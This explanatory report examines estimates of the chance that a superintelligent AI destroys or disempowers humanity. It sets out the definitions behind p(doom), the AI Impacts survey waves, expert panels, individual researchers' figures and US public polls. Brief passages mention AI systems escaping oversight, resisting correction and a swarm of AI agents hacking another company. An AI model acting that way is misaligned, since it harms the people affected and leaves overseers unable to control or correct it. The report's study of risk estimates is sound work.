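# Estimating the chance that a superintelligent rival destroys humanity: what experts, forecasters and the public say, and how far the numbers can be trusted

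## What is being estimated

Researchers, forecasters and polling firms have published estimates of the chance that humanity will face a far more capable power and not survive. Most of these estimates concern artificial intelligence, and a few concern a civilisation from another planet. Nobody has observed such an encounter, so each estimate rests on judgement, analogy or a model. The published figures for AI run from under 1% to over 90%, partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they answer different questions under one name, usually "p(doom)".

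The "p" in p(doom) is mathematical shorthand for "the probability of". The programmer Tim Tyler probably coined the phrase in 2009, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, where he wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. AI researchers took up the term, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

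### The rival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it consists of (one computer, a network of them, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and a single brain beats them at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

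That exclusion is a problem when the rival has many members. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats this case separately. *Collective superintelligence*, on the effective altruism site EA Forum, summarises the idea as a large number of smaller intellects forming a system whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. A population of cooperating AI systems could meet this definition. So could an extraterrestrial civilisation whose members think no better than people do but have a much older science. A general entry on the EA Forum also allows for a biological superintelligence that genetic engineering might produce.

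Survival depends on power, so the most useful definition of a superintelligence here is a system or civilisation that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that matters for gaining and using power. It would still have limits. A page on LessWrong gives the example of tic-tac-toe, a game that a careful player can always draw. Even a superintelligence that plays perfectly cannot beat a careful human within the rules. If it badly wanted to win, though, it might sabotage its opponent, because it has many more options outside the game than within it. Much of the disagreement over survival is about how far a real conflict would limit a superintelligence's options, as the rules of tic-tac-toe do, and how far it would leave other ways to win.

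Official usage is looser. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that has long-term autonomy, can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains, and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape oversight. A machine that only matched people could meet that definition, though it would be a much weaker opponent than the superintelligence Bostrom describes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the order binds only the executive branch and doesn't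 change the legal definition of AI. It gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of the new term. Until Congress adopts one, "super intelligence" in an American government document may refer to ordinary AI software, such as a spam filter.

### What happens to humanity

This report distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species does not recover. Catastrophe, in the forecasting studies, means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive.

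If a rival exterminates humanity, humanity has also lost control of its future, so a consistent person cannot think extinction by a rival is more likely than disempowerment. But humanity could be disempowered without anyone dying, and a catastrophe could kill a billion people and still leave survivors who rebuild and remain in charge. The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* says it is also practical to distinguish extinction from disempowerment, because preventing one plausibly takes different measures from preventing the other. It also says that a person's starting estimate for extinction should differ a good deal from the one for disempowerment.

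"Doom" can mean any of these. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) explained p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave a wider account, in which some speakers mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The technical literature uses the umbrella term "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That covers extinction and, on the usual reading, disempowerment.

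A reader's comment under Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines two people who use the term to mean different things. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90%, meaning disempowerment, while Bob puts his at about 5%, meaning extinction. Bob considers disempowerment 95% likely but accepts it in exchange for progress. They expect nearly the same future and disagree about whether it is tolerable, but their p(doom) figures make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

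The term "loss of control" can also cover minor incidents. The Senate bill applies "loss-of-control scenario" to any case in which an AI system deviates from rules set by its designers or operators. That would include a customer-service program giving a forbidden discount. Disempowerment is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, so no number of such incidents amounts to it, although they may be evidence about how likely it is.

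### By when, and given what

Even when the outcome is fixed, a probability means little without its time frame or the technology it assumes. King lists four readings of p(doom) he has met, and says there are about ten more: AI kills everyone within five to ten years; AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years; people die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual work); or people die soon after someone builds superintelligence.

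An estimate of extinction risk depends first on the period it covers. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would come to 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, tied the figure he published in September 2026 to the next decade. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills humanity at any time. Their numbers are not comparable, however carefully they are stated, because they cover different periods.

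A second condition is that the superintelligence exists. Suppose one person gives a 2% chance that anybody will ever build one and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone, while another gives a 90% chance that somebody will build one and a 2% chance that it would then kill everyone. Both arrive at a total of 1.8%, but they disagree about both of the probabilities behind it. An argument about whether language models can lead to AGI would be relevant to the first person's total and almost irrelevant to the second's.

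The third condition, narrower still, is that a direct confrontation takes place, in which the rival's aims are incompatible with humanity's and the rival acts to get its way. The probability that humanity survives such a confrontation can be called its survival odds. Models of a fight between unequal sides produce estimates of this kind. Survival odds can be very low while the overall risk is small, if confrontation is unlikely.

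The risk also depends on how humanity responds, a condition that people rarely state. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *stop talking about p doom* complained about this omission. The risk might be far lower under effective global regulation than if governments do nothing, but a bare p(doom) makes the danger look fixed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, is hopeful about the response. Axios reported his view that the higher the risk climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Anyone who gives an unconditional figure has already included a guess about how humanity will respond, knowingly or not.

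### A degree of belief

The AISafety.info explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* says that the probability is subjective. A person who gives 20% is expressing how strongly they expect the catastrophe, much as a gambler does when giving odds on a one-off match. An insurer can base a driver's 5% chance of an accident on how often past drivers had one, but there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency here. The figure also doesn't mean a 20% chance that the catastrophe is inevitable, though the word "doom" can suggest that.

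Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has given such figures himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates these probabilities is making a wild guess and is "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted by Axios). That fairly describes where many of the numbers come from, but it doesn't make them meaningless. Degrees of belief have to obey the rules of arithmetic, so a person's estimates can be checked for contradictions, and they should change when new evidence arrives.

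One commenter under King's post argued that such estimates are accurate to a factor of ten at best, so nearly any figure is compatible with anything from 0% to 100%. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53%, and dividing them by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%. The reply is mathematically right, but a range from 1% to 53% is still too wide to be very informative. Anyone who accepts the starting guess of 10% can at least rule out a risk as low as one in a million.

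King also notes that a person's "inside view" can be confused with their final probability. The inside view is the estimate their own reasoning yields. The final probability also allows for the chance that this reasoning is wrong and for disagreement from other informed people, and it can be several times higher or lower.

The usual test of a person's probabilities is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days that a meteorologist gives a 30% chance of rain. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. A meteorologist who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

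Measuring a forecaster's calibration requires many resolved questions, and human extinction is at most one. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would also reveal little about who forecast better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If people are still alive in 2100, the first will have assigned 99% to what happened and the second 90%, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Evidence about a forecaster's skill must therefore come from questions that resolve sooner, and whether that skill carries over to forecasting extinction is itself a matter of judgement.

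### Median and mean

Studies that ask many people have to summarise the answers, and the choice of average can change the result several-fold. Suppose eleven people give these probabilities of extinction, in per cent: 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 95. The median, or middle answer, is 3%. The mean, the sum divided by eleven, is 18%, and eight of the eleven answers are below it.

The mean is higher than the median because most answers are close to zero and none can fall below it, so nothing offsets the few high ones. Removing the answer of 95% lowers the mean from 18% to 10.3%, but the median only from 3% to 2.5%. The median is the better guide to what a typical panel member thinks. A reader who has no idea which member is right, and gives each an equal chance, should use the mean of 18%. Comparing the median of one study with the mean of another is misleading.

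### Four links

The outcomes and conditions fit together in a chain of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps before it have occurred:

P(extinction) = P(rival exists) × P(confrontation, given that it exists) × P(humans lose control, given confrontation) × P(extinction, given that loss)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence this century. She puts the chance of a confrontation at 20% if one is built, the chance that humans would lose that confrontation at 80%, and the chance that a loss would lead to extinction at 50%. A journalist could quote any of these four figures.

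| Headline | Links multiplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Chance that humans lose control | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 9.6% |
| Chance that humans lose control if someone builds superintelligence | 0.2 × 0.8 | 16% |
| Chance of extinction if a confrontation occurs | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |

The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, although all of them follow from the same beliefs. Her probability that humanity survives is 60%, the complement of the figure in the last row. An earlier date would widen the range further. If she gives only a 15% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2035, and the other links keep their probabilities and are resolved by then, her probability of extinction by that year is 1.2%.

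Public statements seldom separate the links. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI (alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions) and joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in this case "most people could die". Axios quoted the remark amid talk of p(doom). His prediction about losing control assumes the first link, adds a condition about alignment, and combines the second and third links. His statement about deaths concerns the fourth link, but "could" is not a probability, and the death of most people is not necessarily extinction.

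The chain also leaves out some of the risks from AI. According to Axios, experts worry about people using powerful AI as a weapon as well as about systems escaping control. If someone released an engineered plague with AI's help, there would be no confrontation with a rival. Humans might also hand over control gradually, without a fight. For someone who takes these possibilities seriously, the product of the four links' probabilities is a lower bound on the total risk from AI, and their p(doom) may reasonably be higher. Some people also include nuclear war or climate change in their figure.

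## What AI researchers and laboratory staff estimate

The largest set of estimates from people who work on AI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the 2024 results in September 2026. The median respondent in 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023.

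### The AI Impacts surveys

According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who has published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Until 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used six venues. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts pays people to take part. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers and heard back from 2,778, a response rate it puts at 15%.

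AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 respondents, a number that also appears in the title of its own summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

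| Wave | Respondents | Year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50% | Median chance of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | at least 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

"High-level machine intelligence" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column combines answers to two different questions. The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is the estimated chance that such machines turn out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 and 2024 figures are the estimated probability that future progress in AI generally will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question has no time limit and doesn't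 assume that anyone builds a superintelligence.

AI Impacts also uses two variants of the general question and randomly assigns each person one of the three versions. One variant adds a hundred-year limit. The other asks about the same outcome happening because humans cannot control advanced AI. In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question and the hundred-year variant, but 10% for the loss-of-control variant. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes can't be more likely through loss of control than through AI in general. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely.

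The doubling overstates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. IFLScience quoted the survey team's breakdown for 2023, in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents chose 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. A difference of ten percentage points in that share was therefore enough to double the median.

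The same applies to the rise between 2023 and 2024. On the general question the median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers became somewhat more worried but not twice as worried. Across all three versions in 2024, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The answers vary widely around both averages. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a survey from December 2024, evidently this one, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In 2023 the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a fair description of the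 numbers, but the answers do show that AI researchers as a group don't regard the danger as negligible.

Every respondent also answers a second question, from 2016, about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence will be. In 2023, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, the low end of the 38% to 51% range that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports. Respondents answer this question on the assumption that the machines will exist, which should raise their estimates, but the estimates were slightly lower. In the same wave, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

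### From the survey to the headline

In early 2024, news outlets reported the 2023 results under headlines such as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The headline omitted disempowerment, which the question also covered, and presented the median of a very wide range of opinions as a view the researchers shared. IFLScience wrongly called the 5% the mean prediction, although the mean was more than three times as high.

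Repeating Gizmodo's error with the new wave would give "a 10% chance that AI kills us all", which the survey doesn't support because AI Impacts never asked about extinction alone. The median for extinction alone can't be above the 10% for both outcomes together, and it could be much lower. For example, a researcher who answers 10% might think that everyone dies in one in five of those futures, which puts extinction at 2%, or in nearly all of them, which puts it close to 10%.

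AI systems give a similar figure. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher answers, with a typical model giving about 7% at the cheap end and 13% at the expensive end. The models are probably not an independent second panel of experts. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published estimates and the companies' training choices, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

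### Objections to the surveys

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the fourth wave didn't answer, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that a response rate near 10% is normal for a mailing of this size, and that most recipients couldn't have known the survey would ask about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest. Even if everyone who quit or skipped the question had been among the least worried respondents, the 2023 median would still have been 5%.

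AI Impacts' best evidence that activists didn't produce its 2023 result comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% said that this was a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it.

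This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule it out. About 760 people in the fourth wave gave 10% or more, roughly 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. Saying that half of all such researchers agree with them assumes that those who didn't reply think much like those who did. AI Impacts has found some differences between the two groups. In 2023 women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so the two gaps partly offset each other. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the last two waves, and a change in who replied could account for some of the modest rise in the figures.

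A second complaint is about sponsorship. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with given resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics in the article say that this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that the way AI Impacts frames its questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and that it pays much of the money to respondents to reduce bias.

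The reply addresses the suspicion that someone bent the results, for which the critics offer no evidence. It doesn't fully answer the point about framing, since a sponsor's interests can determine which questions get asked. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers who could name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about what is happening now. In AI Impacts' own fourth wave, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-made false information, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The surveys measure how likely researchers, when asked, say the worst outcome is, and they shouldn't be read as a ranking of worries.

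The most serious objection is that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't help them predict how governments would react to a dangerous one. Their answers on timing are also unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected date for high-level machine intelligence became twelve years earlier. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be closer together. Dates that shift by half a century with the wording can't come from a settled calculation, and the group's extinction figures probably don't either. People with a forecasting record give much lower figures for extinction.

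AI Impacts concedes most of this, saying there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. It still defends asking for them, arguing that every AI policy already rests on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to collect the forecasts, but it gives less support for preferring these researchers to other well-informed people.

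Respondents also spend little time on each answer, since the whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour and covers many subjects besides extinction. The comparison used to defend AI Impacts against the charge of activist bias makes this problem worse. If people who have barely thought about extinction give the same median as everyone else, 5% may simply be what people write for "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". Someone unused to probabilities might write 5% when 0.01% would express their view better. That could explain many of the answers in the lower half, but it can't easily explain the quarter of respondents who chose 25% or more, since people are unlikely to write 25% when they mean a negligible chance.

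### Other panels

People who work on preventing the disaster give higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed those due to attend, who were leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The median is two and a half times that for AI Impacts' general question, which asked about nearly the same outcome, even though the 2100 deadline should, if anything, have lowered the answers. Rapid progress in AI during the fourteen months between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably reflects who was surveyed.

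In late 2025, an international panel of 272 experts, convened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction, though people easily mistake them for that. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted as catastrophic.

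A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and the forecasting studies set their threshold for a catastrophe more than 800 times as high. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert could expect several of these outcomes and still consider extinction by AI almost impossible.

The experts gave a separate number to each risk, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that they saw a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying failure, it would stay at 10%. The panel's individual ratings aren't enough to determine where the total lies between these limits.

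In the newest survey, conducted in the first days of October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it is that an AI system able to improve itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% called it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The survey didn't ask for percentages, and a major risk may never turn into a disaster, so the answers can't be converted into a p(doom). The sample is also small. But these researchers answered more than a year and a half after AI Impacts' respondents, and after the events of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts one of those events, in which a swarm of 700 AI agents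 inside OpenAI hacked into another company.

### Individuals in the autumn of 2026

Most of the estimates that circulated after Coxon's resignation came from individuals. Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article changed this to "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him.

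Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date in the interview cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Williams' figure is seven times Hubinger's minimum of 10%, but the gap in yearly risk is wider. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% over three years is about 33% a year, roughly thirty times as high. Some of this gap must come from Williams' assumption that nobody intervenes. Irving's 50% can't be converted to a yearly risk.

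Others sounded just as alarmed but gave no number. Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), presented this as support for a warning about extinction, though he described disempowerment. By contrast, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, told Scripps News that the most likely outcome is the death of literally everyone.

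Most of the sceptics decline to give a probability, but they explain which step in the argument for the risk they doubt. Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that a superintelligent rival is coming soon. He argues that present systems improve at objectives people set for them, and that no one has shown how this would become a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

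Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the last link. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares building a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. This is a strong point against the idea that a clever design is enough, but it applies to only one method of killing and is based on the difficulties of human laboratories, which a superintelligence might overcome.

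Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to making these estimates at all. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that these aren't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a related objection at length. Khlaaf is right about the number itself, since humanity's survival wouldn't refute it, but the reasons behind it can be tested before the outcome is known. Experiments can show whether AI systems resist correction or can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, and the results ought to change the estimate.

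### Who ends up giving a number

People who think the risk is high are overrepresented among those quoted. Someone who considers the probability meaningless won't give one, and a refusal gives journalists little to report. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little reason to post about it. An average of the figures in the press would cover only the people who volunteer them, so it would be higher than the average opinion in the field by an unknown amount.

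Interest in the subject also affects who is available to be surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer before the event was around 50%, among people who had chosen to attend an event on this topic.

The same thing happens more slowly when people choose careers. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates have just heard the arguments about AI. A hundred of them put the risk at 30% and the other 900 at 2%, so the median is 2% and the mean 4.8%. Half of the worried group goes into AI safety, but only one in twenty of the others does. The field then has 50 people who say 30% and 45 who say 2%. Its median is 30% and its mean almost 17%, although none of them has learned anything since graduating. A survey of the field's leaders would show great concern whether or not they had found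 reasons for it in their work.

The safety leaders may still be right. They have spent years on a question that AI Impacts' typical respondent has discussed only a few times, and some of them may have become worried because of what they found. But their agreement with one another is weak evidence, because it is part of what brought them together.

At the companies that build the most advanced systems, who chooses to work there can push staff estimates of the risk up or down. A person who is convinced that the product will kill everyone may refuse to join, or may leave, as Coxon did. Those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the work continuing, which gives them a motive to judge the risk acceptable. But Anthropic also employs people like Hubinger specifically to work on the danger, and reporters call those employees. No survey has sampled the staff of these companies systematically.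 Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its own sample contains too few of them, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes its invitation list.

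## What the public says, and how the question changes the answer

Most American adults told pollsters in September 2026 that they worry about AI as a threat to humanity. Pollsters largely avoid the selection problem of the expert panels, because they recruit people who didn't choose AI as a career or a cause. But few of their respondents have thought about extinction before, so the question's wording and the answer choices strongly affect the results.

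### Three polls in September 2026

Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Answers differed only modestly by party. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain".

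Both news reports describe a question about whether AI *could* destroy humanity. A person can be almost certain that a loaded gun could kill someone without expecting it to. Of the one in six Americans (17%) who said AI could destroy humanity, some were probably predicting that it would, while others meant only that the danger is real. Neither report mentions a deadline, so the answers may refer to the next decade or to the next thousand years.

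In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned may therefore be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using AI, rather than a superintelligent rival.

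CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, comes closer to the idea of a rival. Most Americans in that poll worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But harm includes events far less severe than extinction, such as an AI agent emptying a few thousand bank accounts.

All three polls followed unusually alarming news. Public First began its interviews within days of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and one day after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Some of the concern may fade once the news is no longer recent.

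### From words to probabilities

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on how likely it is. A parent may worry more about a one-in-a-thousand chance that a child's fever is meningitis than about a 50% chance that it is a cold. Similarly, a respondent could reasonably be "very concerned" about a 1% risk of extinction. Another might put the risk at 20% but feel calm, because the danger seems distant or because worrying won't help. So the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll is the share of people who are concerned, and we can't infer from it even a minimum probability that they would give.

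"Moderate risk" is no easier to convert into a probability. In the Politico poll, 37% of respondents chose one of the two stronger answers and 22% chose very small or none. Another 15% presumably didn't know or chose something weaker than "moderate". In either case the middle respondent answered "moderate", so the public's median probability is whatever that person meant by the word, which we can't determine from the poll. If it was 1%, the median American is less worried than the median AI researcher, but if it was 30%, far more worried.

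Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" refer only to probability, but people attach very different numbers to them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), recalls a podcast with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the podcast's interviewer asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said no, and suggested about 15%. That is higher than the AI Impacts median, which many people consider alarming. A poll that recorded only the word "unlikely" would put Khan in the same group as someone who thinks the chance is one in a million.

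### Asking for a percentage

Asking for a number removes the ambiguity of the words but introduces other problems. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and published the results in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The CAIS statement is a sentence from the non-profit Center for AI Safety saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The median answer was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure as the public's view. An estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero.

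Of the round numbers people favour, 50% is particularly hard to interpret. It may be a considered judgement that the chances are even, or mean "I don't know", as "fifty-fifty" often does in conversation. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 respondents answer 2% and the other 200 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is then 11.6%, almost six times the answer given by everyone who had an opinion. Offering "don't know" as a separate answer would help, as would asking people how confident they are.

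The percentage scale also has too few steps near zero. If a survey accepts only whole numbers, someone who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 must write either 0%, which means it can't happen, or 1%, which is a thousand times their estimate. If the survey accepts decimals, they can write 0.001%, but most people never write such a number and may not know how it differs from 0.1%.

A poll about extinction may raise people's estimates of the risk by making them think about it. Morris (2023), writing for FRI in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but tend to treat it as much bigger than it is when asked to think about it.

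### The "1 in X" experiment

FRI tested how much the scale matters. It recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100, both from any cause and from AI. The median answers were 5% and 2%. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that FRI then gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". These were events like death by lightning, which he puts at around 1 in 300,000.

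| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with rare events for comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The medians fell almost a million-fold between the two questions, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI. No argument about AI changes people's estimates by anywhere near this much. Their view of AI's share of the danger changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first scale and 50% on the second. People apparently had a fairly stable sense of how the risks compare, but not of how large they are.

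Because the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples of rare events at the same time, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Readers debated this in the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One suggested that the format was responsible, since people associate "1 in a million" with lotteries and percentages with elections, where most chances lie between 5% and 95%. Another thought the examples had more effect, and proposed testing this by showing one group rare events with probabilities as percentages and another group common events in the "1 in X" form. If the second group still gave tiny answers, the format would be the cause.

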